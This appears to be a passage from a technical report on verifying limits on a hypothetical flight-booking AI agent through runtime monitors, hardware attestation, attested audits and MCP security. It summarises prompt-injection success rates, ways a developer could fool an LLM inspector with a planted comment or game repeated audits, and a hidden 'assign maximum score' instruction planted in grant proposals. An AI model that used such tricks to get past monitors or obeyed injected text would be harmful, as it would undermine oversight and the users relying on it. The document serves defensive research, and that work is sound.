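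FORGE can enforce different policies on the same agent. Palumbo and colleagues compared two of them, using GPT-4o with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The first policy, from FIDES, prohibits consequential actions once the model has read untrusted text. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its details, such as the recipient, come from. Another system, Progent, checks the names and arguments of tool calls against fixed rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports Progent's latest results. Ray tested a small language model as the judge.

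| Monitor | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| FORGE, own policy | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| Ray's language model judge | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the starting points differ, and Ray measured completed tasks during attacks while the other figures come from runs without attacks. The two FORGE policies can be compared. The FIDES policy stopped slightly more attacks, but because of label creep the agent completed only about half as many tasks as with FORGE's own policy. Ray's judge achieved its low attack rate by blocking 78% of all tool calls.

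A monitor can also make an agent more useful. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customers who wanted to book, change or cancel flights. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three did slightly worse. When FORGE refuses an action, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct the mistake and try again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) similarly found that simple checks can raise success rates by stopping actions that would have made the task impossible to complete. L2 and L4 should hardly reduce the flight agent's usefulness, because they only affect payments that the user would not want or should at least see.

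Refusals can also have unwanted effects, because the agent may respond by trying something else. In a paired test of 389 tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the judge and five that succeeded only with it. A platform should therefore test the agent with the monitor on, rather than apply the rules to records of unmonitored runs.

These results are weaker evidence that a monitor can stop a dishonest developer. In most of the tests, the attacker can only plant text in a tool result, whereas the flight agent's developer writes the prompt and can study the published monitor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it inserted the harmful tool call directly, as if the attacker had full control of the model, and 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. *guardscope* reports only one published test in which the attack was adapted to a monitor with fixed rules. That test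 used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood it. The weakness of this evidence matters less for L2, where the monitor only has to add numbers correctly.

A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In one test on travel tasks, an agent under attack emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The monitor allowed the email because the written policy did not forbid it. L3 would have blocked it because L3 names the airline as the only permitted recipient.

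### Sorting the five limits

The flight agent's limits fall into four groups, depending on who can enforce them and how reliably. L3 appears twice because its group depends on how the user enters the passport number.

| Limit | Who or what can enforce it | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2: 500 euros a day | Owner of the resource, without attestation | Payment provider keeps one total per user | Payments through another provider |
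| L4: approval above 200 euros | Owner of the resource, without attestation | Payment provider asks the user directly | Several payments below 200 euros |
| L1: permitted services only | Attested wrapper | Checks every connection at the network exit | A permitted service forwards data |
| L3: passport number from a form | Attested wrapper | Inserts the number only in messages to the airline | The airline passes it on |
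| L3: passport number in a chat or photo | Fallible classifier in the wrapper | Searches the text or image for the number | The classifier misses it |
| L5: no favours for commission | Not enforceable by watching actions | | The agent favours airlines unnoticed |

A platform should start with the payment provider, because a cap there holds even if the developer has stolen the chip's signing key or runs an unrestricted agent. The provider is also better placed to enforce L4, because it can ask the user for approval in its own app. If the wrapper asks through a chat account that the developer controls, the developer can answer "yes" on the user's behalf.

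No resource owner can enforce L1 or L3. The airline sees only the messages it receives, and an advertiser who buys passport numbers has no reason to refuse them. The platform therefore needs evidence about the software that handles the data, which makes attestation worthwhile for these two limits.

For L5, the wrapper can enforce only related rules. It could show the cheapest flight next to the recommendation, which is easy to check in every response. It could also remove the airlines' names before the secret program ranks the flights, although the program might still recognise an airline from its departure times. Both rules make it harder to favour an airline, but the agent could comply with them and still prefer flights that pay commission. To detect that, someone has to give the agent the same request with and without a commission and compare the answers.

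## Testing a hidden model or prompt and certifying the result

A developer who runs the comparison that would expose a breach of L5 could invent the result. The platform could run it instead, but only if the developer handed over the prompt and the weights.

A hash of the secret part does not reveal what it contains. If the wrapper also signed a hash of the prompt, the platform could tell when the developer replaced the prompt, but not whether it was neutral or listed the airlines to favour.

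### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Two groups of researchers addressed this problem in 2004 by proposing that a remote computer should prove what its software does rather than which software it runs.

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz criticised attestation by hash as static and inexpressive. In their design, the hash identifies only a language-based virtual machine, a program such as the Java virtual machine that runs other programs. This machine observes the program it runs and can attest to its properties, for example that data from one source never reaches another, so outsiders do not need to know the program. The checker in Confidential Attestation, which looks for inserted tests in secret machine code, works on the same principle.

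The mechanisms in Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* translate a required property into concrete configurations and back, according to Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005). A trusted third party can do this translation. For the flight agent, an auditor who has read the secret prompt could sign the statement "The prompt with the hash 8e1d does not mention commission." The platform would then check the auditor's signature and compare the hash, without seeing the prompt.

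Either way, a person or program has to verify that the property holds. A virtual machine can do this for rules about data flow, and an auditor can do it for a two-page prompt. But nobody can detect a preference for certain airlines by reading billions of weights, so the evidence for L5 has to come from running the agent on test cases. A TEE allows this without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

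### A benchmark inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed such a test for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions. For the flight agent, the platform could take the regulator's place.
2. A new TEE starts from a published image, generates a key pair and attests its public key. Both sides check this attestation.
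3. The auditor encrypts the test program and the questions for the TEE, and the provider does the same with the model. Neither side sees what the other has loaded.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the system. The test produces one overall result.
5. The TEE signs a document with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, together with the result, and publishes it in a log.

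Users still need to know that the model answering them is the one that was tested. A second TEE therefore fetches the signed test result from the log before it serves anyone. When the provider loads the model, this TEE hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the signed result. Every answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, the user's question, the answer and the test result. A user who receives a harmful answer can show it to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

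Secret questions also make the test harder to cheat, because the provider cannot train the model on them beforehand.

Schnabl and colleagues built this for a model that answers questions, so a test of the flight agent would need some additions. The hash has to cover the weights, the secret prompt and any secret code. The test program has to include a simulated flight search and a simulated payment service, and it has to work when the auditor does not know where the commission enters. If the secret prompt contains "prefer Airline A", the auditor cannot switch the commission off, but it can submit the same list of flights twice, with the airlines' names swapped the second time. A neutral agent should usually recommend the same price and departure time in both cases, unless the airlines differ in something that matters to the traveller, such as baggage rules.

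The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory. The researchers sent 500 prompts per benchmark and compared the enclave with ordinary servers:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers, general knowledge | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
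| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced the speed only slightly, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the added cost comes from doing without a graphics processor, which Nitro Enclaves cannot use. Schnabl and colleagues put that cost difference at a factor of 21.7, but their figure compares setups with and without a graphics processor, neither using an enclave. Per token, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor.

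For the flight agent, 3,000 test requests of 500 tokens each would total 1.5 million tokens. At these rates, the enclave would take more than nine days and cost 87 dollars, while the graphics processor would take about two hours and cost less than two dollars. A company that takes payments can afford 87 dollars, but nine days is a long wait for a developer who changes the prompt every week. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with their own TEE could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

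They also let a provider test the compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. They regard the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation, but this is hard to accept for L5. The two versions differed by more than seven percentage points on the knowledge test, partly because they also ran with different context sizes, and nobody knows whether a preference for certain airlines survives compression unchanged. The platform should require the developer to serve the version that was tested.

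The audit can also run on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But then breaking any one of them is enough to leak the model or the questions.

### Linking the test to the training and the answers

A developer might want to prove several facts about a hidden model, including its test results. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) starts from model cards, the short documents in which companies such as Google describe a model's training, purpose and test results. Readers have to trust that the company's descriptions are accurate. The model-sharing site Hugging Face offers to calculate and sign some of the figures itself, but the developer has to give it the model.

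Laminator instead runs the calculation inside a TEE at the developer's end. A published measuring program hashes the inputs, performs the calculation, hashes the output, and has the hardware sign all the hashes. Duddu and colleagues also propose a new "inference card", which records that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain input.

Laminator uses Intel's SGX enclaves and can only handle small models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the method to language models by combining an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, which attests its own configuration. Several proofs of this kind would be useful for the flight agent:

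| Proof | What the hardware signs | What it could show about L5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | Hashes of a dataset and of a statistic about it | Few training examples recommend a sponsored flight |
| Fine-tuning | Hashes of the old model, the training data, the settings and the new model | The developer trained the model on those examples |
| Evaluation | Hashes of the model, the test questions and the score | The model rarely favours an airline in the test |
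| Inference | Hashes of the model, the question and the answer | The tested model wrote this recommendation |

The proofs form a chain when the hashes match. If the dataset in the first proof has the same hash as the training data in the second, and the new model in the second has the same hash as the model in the other two, a verifier can connect a recommendation to the data behind it without seeing the data or the model. Developers usually clean and reformat their data before training, which changes the hash and breaks the chain. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore add a proof that one dataset came from another by a stated procedure.

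Large training sets caused another difficulty. They do not fit into protected memory, so the program reads single records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while it trains. A dishonest host could replace a record after the program has hashed the dataset and before it uses the record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and combines the results by multiplication:

MSH = h(r₁) × h(r₂) × … × h(rₙ)

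Here r₁ to rₙ are the records, h turns each record into a large number, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The same records always give the same value, because numbers can be multiplied in any order. Each record also includes its position in the dataset, which prevents the host from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 12.

With Llama-3.1-8B, producing a proof lengthened a knowledge test from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes when the questions fitted into memory, and a chat of 50 questions from 227 to 256 seconds. The relative slowdown was larger for a single question, which took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program has to hash the 15-gigabyte model first. These comparisons leave out any slowdown from the TEE itself, because all the runs took place in one.

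An inference proof in PAL\*M covers the question, the earlier conversation, the model and the answer, but its definition has no separate entry for a system prompt. This is a serious omission for an agent, because a sentence in the prompt can decide which airline the agent recommends. It should be easy to fix, since adding a property only requires another measuring program.

Two other limits are more fundamental. First, Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, so the developer should not run these proofs on a server in its own office. Second, a TEE can attest only to what it computes. It can count the sponsored recommendations in a dataset, but someone else has to certify where the dataset came from. Duddu and colleagues allow trusted certifiers to provide signed statements for this.

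### A language model that reads the secret

Tests show only how the agent behaved in the situations the auditor thought of. For example, if a prompt told the agent to favour sponsored flights only from 1 December, a test in October would not reveal the instruction, but anyone who read the prompt would see it.

A language model inside a TEE could do this reading. The developer would load the agent's code and prompt, and the platform would load an open-weight model with published instructions to look for anything that could violate L5. The TEE would release only a score from 0 to 10, signed together with the hashes of the agent, the inspecting model and the instructions, and then delete everything. No person would see the secret, and the score itself would reveal very little about it, since a choice among eleven scores carries only about 3.5 bits.

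The weakness of this arrangement is the inspector, which makes mistakes. A platform that sees only the score of 9 cannot check the reasoning behind it. The inspector also reads text that the developer wrote, so the developer could add a comment to the ranking code saying that an auditor has approved the function below. In Ray's test of language models as judges, a short statement of this kind made most of the models miss far more harmful actions. As with a public guardrail, the developer can also test revisions against the inspector in private until one scores high enough.

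Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, deals with the same weakness in a different setting. A public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. It keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot write for the machine, but an applicant who appeals should be able to have an auditor check that the agency used the declared model and rules. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, rules, prompt and software in advance. For each proposal, a TEE then signs a record that contains:

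- the hash of the file that the applicant submitted
- the hash of the cleaned text that the model read
- the measurement of the model and the scoring rules
- the time and the model's evaluation.

The cleaning defends against applicants who hide instructions in their proposals, for example "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. A program removes invisible text and control characters, looks for sentences that resemble commands, and records everything suspicious in a report for the auditor. Bicakci acknowledges that new ways of hiding instructions will get past it. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it to check that nobody removed a paragraph that would have changed the score. Bicakci has not measured how well or how fast the design works. A human panel makes the final decision on each grant.

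An inspector for the flight agent could use some of this. A cleaning program could delete all comments from the code and replace variable names with neutral ones, which would remove most places where a developer could put a misleading remark. This doesn't work for the prompt, because it consists of instructions to a language model, which the inspector has to read. The platform could keep the inspector's instructions secret, as the agency does with its scoring rules, so that the developer can't practise against them. Users would then have to trust the platform, as with a secret filter.

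A low score is therefore more useful than a high one. The platform could refuse the agent or ask for a human auditor when the score is low, but it should not treat a high score, such as 9, as evidence that L5 holds.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the dependence on a chip maker that all the methods so far share. It is a piece of data that shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without disclosing them. For each answer, the developer then proves that it knows weights matching the commitment and that the model with these weights produces this answer from the question. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one would require breaking the underlying mathematics rather than a chip.

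Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. They also warn that many people use "zero-knowledge" for any short proof of a calculation, whether or not it hides the inputs. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret has to make sure that the chosen proof system hides them.

Producing the proof is the slowest step. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* cites about 13 minutes for one proven answer from a language model. At that speed, 3,000 test answers would take 27 days on one machine, and a booking for which the agent calls the model ten times would take more than two hours. That figure is for a system published in 2024, and newer ones may be considerably faster, but in April 2026 Bicakci still considered the computation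 for such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. By comparison, PAL\*M adds about half a minute to a single answer, or 0.6 seconds per answer in a chat of 50 questions.

For now, the flight agent's developer could use zero-knowledge proofs for at most a small component, such as a simple ranking formula. The proofs would also leave L3 unprotected, because the developer runs the calculation on its own machine and sees the passport number.

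### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the classifier has to recognise passport numbers that users type into the chat. An auditor tests it in a TEE on 3,000 messages containing passport numbers, and it recognises every one. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have occurred in the test.

If the classifier fails with probability p, and the tests are independent of each other, it passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

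(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001 = 0.1%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, a clean result in 3,000 tests would have had less than a 5% chance. A handy approximation for the bound is 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is at most (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | About 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

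An agent that passes all 3,000 tests could therefore still leak about 100 passport numbers in 100,000 messages. A busy travel platform could handle that many messages in a few weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones. If the auditor wrote them all in English, the bound does not apply to a user who writes in Greek or spells out digits as words. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 messages are variations on 30 templates, they may provide hardly more evidence than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. For L5, the auditor has to vary the customers as well as the flights, because Wu and colleagues found differences between rich and poor customers.

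The test of L5 is less precise because a language model may give different recommendations for the same request by chance. The auditor therefore has to compare how often the agent recommends a flight with and without the favoured airline's name on it. With 3,000 independent requests of each kind and a rate near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The test could easily miss a real bias of that size, which would affect 2,500 of 100,000 bookings. It would reliably detect the large effects that Wu and colleagues reported, but a developer who favours a sponsor only when two flights are nearly equal could go undetected.

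A developer can also distort the result by repeating the audit and publishing only the best run. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the same compressed model produced toxic outputs in 1.7%, 2.0% and 2.4% of cases on three machines, and they attributed such small differences to random sampling. An agent that fails in 0.2% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 500 tests without a failure, so a developer would need about three attempts on average to get a clean result. Lengthening the audit to 3,000 tests reduces that chance to 0.25%. Counting attempts would also help. In Attestable Audits, the TEE publishes an attestation of its key before anyone loads a model, and a platform could demand a published result for every audit that a developer has started.

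### When the prompt changes

A certificate from such a test applies to one combination of weights, prompt, code and test. If the developer changes a word in the prompt, even to correct a spelling mistake, the hash changes and the certificate no longer matches. The platform sees only the hashes, so it cannot tell a correction from a new instruction to favour Airline A. Small changes can also have large effects. Requesting a neutral table sharply reduced sponsored recommendations in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. A sentence in the secret prompt could increase them just as sharply.

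Jin and colleagues see an advantage in enforcing a guardrail during each response, because a developer can then change the agent without repeating an audit. That works for limits that a guardrail can check, but for L5 the developer has to repeat the test after every change. This is realistic if the test runs overnight on a graphics processor. The developer can test less often by keeping information that changes, such as today's date or a list of closed airports, out of the prompt and having the wrapper insert it in a fixed place. A reviewer must then make sure that the developer cannot insert instructions there.

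To connect the certificate to the prompt, the developer must publish a value that stands for the prompt. An ordinary hash is risky because a competitor can test guesses against it, for example by trying "Prefer Airline A if it costs at most 10% more" with every airline and percentage. Long prompts are safer, but many developers change only a few words of a public template. The published hashes in Bicakci's design have the same problem if the scoring rules are short or follow a standard pattern.

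A salted commitment prevents such guessing. The developer generates a long random number, called a salt, and publishes

c = Hash(salt, prompt)

The competitor would now have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible if it is 256 random bits. The developer is still bound to the prompt, because finding a different salt and prompt with the same hash would mean breaking the hash function. The developer would load the prompt and the salt into the TEE for the test, and the TEE would calculate c and sign it together with the test result. The wrapper that serves users would calculate c the same way when it starts, reject any prompt that doesn't match, and include c in its attestations.

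If users later complain about biased recommendations, the developer can give the prompt and the salt to an auditor, who recalculates c to confirm that the agent used that prompt. The commitment cannot force the developer to disclose them, and a developer with something to hide might claim to have lost the salt. The platform's contract should therefore treat a missing salt as a breach of L5, or require the developer to deposit a copy with the auditor before the agent is deployed.

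## Agents whose parts run in different places

A certificate that ties a test result to a prompt and a set of weights is useful only if the wrapper itself loads both. Many agents instead call a model, a search service and other agents on other companies' machines, which the wrapper's attestation does not cover.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a flight to Lisbon and a train to the airport. The flight agent's developer rents its language model from an outside provider and leaves the train to a rail agent, which another company built. The developer has added all the necessary addresses to the list in L1. The booking then goes through these steps:

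| Step | Who runs it | Covered by the wrapper's attestation | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The wrapper takes the request and the passport number | Developer, in a TEE | Yes | The published code contains a mistake |
| 2. The flight search returns offers | Tool provider | No | The search leaves out cheap flights |
| 3. The model picks a flight | Model provider | No | A different model answers |
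| 4. The rail agent books a train | Another developer | No | The rail agent overspends or sells the traveller's data |
| 5. The wrapper checks the payment and sends it | Developer, in a TEE | Yes | Another copy of the wrapper keeps a separate total |
| 6. The airline issues the ticket | Airline | No | The airline passes on the passport number |

The attestation covers only steps 1 and 5, but a limit can still hold if the wrapper checks everything the other steps could use to break it. For L2, the model can run anywhere, because it only proposes payments and the wrapper decides whether to send them. The model and the flight search can't break L3, because the wrapper gives them a placeholder instead of the passport number.

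The rail agent is a problem for L2 if it charges the user's card itself, because that payment does not pass through the wrapper. L5 has gaps at steps 2 and 3, because the wrapper cannot detect that a cheaper flight is missing from a list of offers, or determine from a recommendation why the model made it.

A limit therefore holds for the whole booking only if every step that could break it is either attested or mediated by an attested component.

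### Which model answered

When the wrapper connects to the model provider, it checks the certificate for the provider's address, as a web browser does. It can then prove that it sent a particular prompt there and received a particular answer, but not which model produced it. The platform should also check who owns the address. If the flight agent's developer owns it, the "model service" could be a program that adds an instruction to favour Airline A and forwards the prompt to a real model.

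Substituting a different model matters most for L5, because the wrapper still checks payments and passport data whichever model answers. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models in how often they recommended sponsored flights, so one model passing a test is not evidence that another would pass.

Outsiders can try to detect a substitution from the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods, mainly against a provider that serves a compressed copy of the advertised model to save memory:

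- **Classifying the text.** Classifiers trained to tell the original from the compressed copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research had reached about 98% for entirely different models.
- **Asking the model what it is.** Models gave at most their family name and their maker, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a knowledge test and its compressed copy 77.84%.
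- **Comparing distributions of answers.** When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, a statistical test did no better than chance.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word works better, but many providers do not disclose these probabilities, and the auditor needs the original weights to make the comparison.

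*API-TAIL* needs only the text of the answers, although it also requires the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs this model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each answer:

z = (S − E) / D

Here S is the answer's total surprise, which is high if the advertised model assigns its words low probability. E is the total surprise expected if that model had written the answer, and D is the standard deviation. An answer from the advertised model usually has a z near 0, and one from another model may have a z well above that.

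Honest providers can also have unusual scores, because they use a different temperature (the setting for how random the output is) or add their own system prompts. These choices shift the scores of all the answers together, so *API-TAIL* first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

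Each audit used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 test settings, the method caught a provider in at least 69% of audits when the provider substituted 10% of its answers. However, when the requests resembled those of ordinary users, the method completely missed one substitute used for 10% of answers, an older release of the same model on its developer's own platform.

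A platform could run such an audit weekly if the flight agent uses an open-weight model. It should send the test requests through the wrapper, mixed with real ones, so that the provider cannot easily recognise them. The method does not work for a closed model because outsiders do not have the weights. An audit also tests a batch of answers, so it cannot show which model recommended the flight to Lisbon.

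### Extending the attestation to a graphics processor

A model service can prove which model it runs if it attests its software and includes a hash of the weights in the attestation. Large models need a graphics processor (GPU), but an ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory. NVIDIA's H100 and some newer GPUs have a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory too.

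Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe how the two processors can attest jointly:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU. It checks the GPU's identity, its firmware and whether it supports the confidential mode.
2. The machine and the GPU authenticate each other and agree on keys. They then encrypt all data that passes between them, and the GPU rejects requests from the host that arrive any other way.
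3. When the user requests an attestation, the virtual machine adds a hash of the GPU's report to the nonce and the key hash in the data field of the AMD report.
4. The user checks both reports.

The hash of the GPU's report prevents the host from pairing the virtual machine's report with one from an unrelated GPU. The user also has to check the measurement of the software that examined the GPU, because a malicious program could skip the first two steps.

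Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first word, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Wait for the first word, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Output per second, 1 request | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | −15% |
| Output per second, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | −3% |

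A busy provider would lose only about 3% of its output in exchange for proof of which model answered. Forough and colleagues cite other benchmarks with losses of 4 to 8%, and note that researchers have hardly studied models with 405 billion weights or more. The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer the attestation. If it does not, the flight agent's developer can itself run an open-weight model on a confidential GPU. In both cases the proof depends on AMD's or Intel's attestation and on NVIDIA's, which the TEE.fail attack also defeated.

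### Signed transcripts of web sessions

Most airlines and search services do not run in a TEE, and a user may want evidence of what one of them returned. For example, the developer could claim that the flight search offered nothing below 240 euros. A saved copy of the web session would not prove the claim, because both sides of a website's encrypted connection hold the keys. The developer could alter the answer afterwards and encrypt it again.

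If the wrapper makes the connection, it can sign the transcript with a key from its attestation. Without a TEE, a protocol such as TLSNotary can split the client's key between the client and a notary during the session, so the client cannot forge the website's answer alone. The notary signs a commitment to the session without seeing its contents, and the client can later disclose selected parts. Users have to trust the notary not to collude with the client.

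Such a transcript could show that the search service returned a flight for 190 euros that the agent did not recommend, but not that the service's list was complete or fair. Similarly, a signed transcript of an exchange with a model provider would confirm the address and the answer, but not which model produced the answer.

### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

The developer can leave fewer steps uncovered by moving more of them into the same TEE. Bodea and colleagues built Omega to do this by running several agents and their language model in one AMD confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU.

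They first considered giving every agent a confidential virtual machine of its own. Each one took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on a server. Omega instead isolates the agents from one another inside a single machine, using the privilege levels of AMD's hardware:

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Monitor | Measures the other software and controls access to memory |
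| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, checks their calls against a policy and keeps the log |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and language model | Each has its own memory and no direct access to the network or disk |

This arrangement suits the flight agent because Omega treats agents as untrusted. The developer could load its secret code at level 2, where the hardware would prevent that code from altering the policy at level 1. Omega also numbers saved entries with a counter that only goes up, so nobody can restore an old file. The spending total for L2 needs this protection when the wrapper restarts.

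#### Attesting only what changed

Hashing a large model for every request would take too long. Omega therefore measures each part once, keeps the result in protected memory and adds only what is new:

| Part | Time to attest | When Omega does it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Before a user's first request |
| Language model | 15.6 s | At the agent application's first use |
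| Agent | 1.6 s | At the agent application's first use |
| Request and answer | About 0.2 s | Every time |

The first booking would therefore need about 26 seconds for attestation, and later ones 0.2 seconds. The report for each answer combines the stored hashes with hashes of the request, the user's policy and the answer. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing cryptographic protocols, to prove that a valid report implies that a genuine copy of Omega computed the answer, if the attestation by AMD and NVIDIA works.

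Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement, so later reports would look the same if an attacker took over the running orchestrator.

#### Rules for tool and agent calls

An Omega policy consists of conditions on the destination of a call, the function and its arguments. A rule for L4 could look like this:

```
allow_payment :- endpointIs("payment-service") ∧ functionIs("pay")
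                 ∧ (le(argVal("amount"), 200) ∨ userAllows("pay"))
```

The rule permits a payment if the amount is at most 200 ("le" means "less than or equal to") or the user agrees. Similar rules can restrict which other agents the flight agent may contact. The language can also count calls, but it cannot check a running total of amounts, so it cannot express L2 exactly. The developer could allow two payments of at most 250 euros each, provided the count covers a whole day and all of the user's sessions. This would limit spending to 500 euros, but it would also block a single ticket for 300 euros.

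Omega checks these rules outside the agent. A check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the language model.

#### Tests and exclusions

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with a modified version of *MCPSecBench* (2025), a collection of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They wrote five types of new attacks, such as making the agent buy a second guitar or email a secret file to the attacker. With GPT OSS 120B as the agent's model, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one.

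This result is weak evidence of how well people would write policies in practice, because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, and the tools were simulated. In one of the five attack types, the attacker raises the amount of a transfer. The policy only requires the user to confirm the transfer, so the protection depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

In the same tests, the agent called the right tool 99% of the time in normal operation, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policy in place. A much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, fell from 76% in normal operation to 27.3% with the policy. A policy can block a harmful payment, but it often can't ensure that the agent completes the user's task, such as booking a flight.

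An agent in Omega started in about 0.1 seconds. On simulated websites, each of its steps took 5 to 20% less time than when every agent had its own confidential virtual machine. The steps took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, neither of which offers protection from the host.

However, the prototype used for these measurements did not yet have the separation by privilege level or the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This is plausible because agents rarely switch levels, but nobody has yet shown that the complete design works. Omega also does not claim to protect against physical attacks, side channels or denial of service, so it is no more suitable than other TEEs for a server in the developer's own office.

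If the rail company agreed to load its agent into the same machine, one attestation could cover both agents. It still wouldn't cover airlines or most search services.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's software, called the host, connects to servers that offer tools. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), a server that runs as a local process shares the host's trust boundary, while one on the network needs the same protections as any web application. For the flight agent, a local server could be part of the measured wrapper, but the flight search runs on another company's machine.

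MCP prescribes the form of messages and gives every request a number that the response must repeat. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) notes that MCP has no built-in way to authenticate requests and responses or keep them confidential, so developers add their own encryption and signatures. Encrypting the connection protects messages in transit, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest server.

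Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined the specification of December 2024, which later versions may have changed, and found three weaknesses:

- **Unverified capabilities.** A server describes its own capabilities, and the host has no independent source to check them against. A server that registered only to supply documents can later ask the host to run a prompt.
- **Unmarked prompts.** When a server asks the host to run a prompt, it can label the text as coming from the user. None of three popular hosts showed users the difference.
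- **No separation between servers.** The model reads the answers of all servers together. A dishonest hotel search could therefore include text that makes the model pay through the payment server.

Researchers ran 847 attacks on agents with older models such as GPT-4o. Overall, 26.4% succeeded when the agent called its tools directly and 52.8% when it used MCP. With five servers, one of them hostile, the success rate was 78.3%.

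#### What AttestMCP adds

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. An authority, such as the company that makes the host, signs a certificate that lists what a server may do. Every message carries the server's name, the time, a nonce and a code that only someone with the right key can compute. The host rejects messages that are older than 30 seconds or reuse a nonce. It also marks prompts that come from a server and asks the user before data from one server goes to another.

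| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool answer | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompt sent by a server | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

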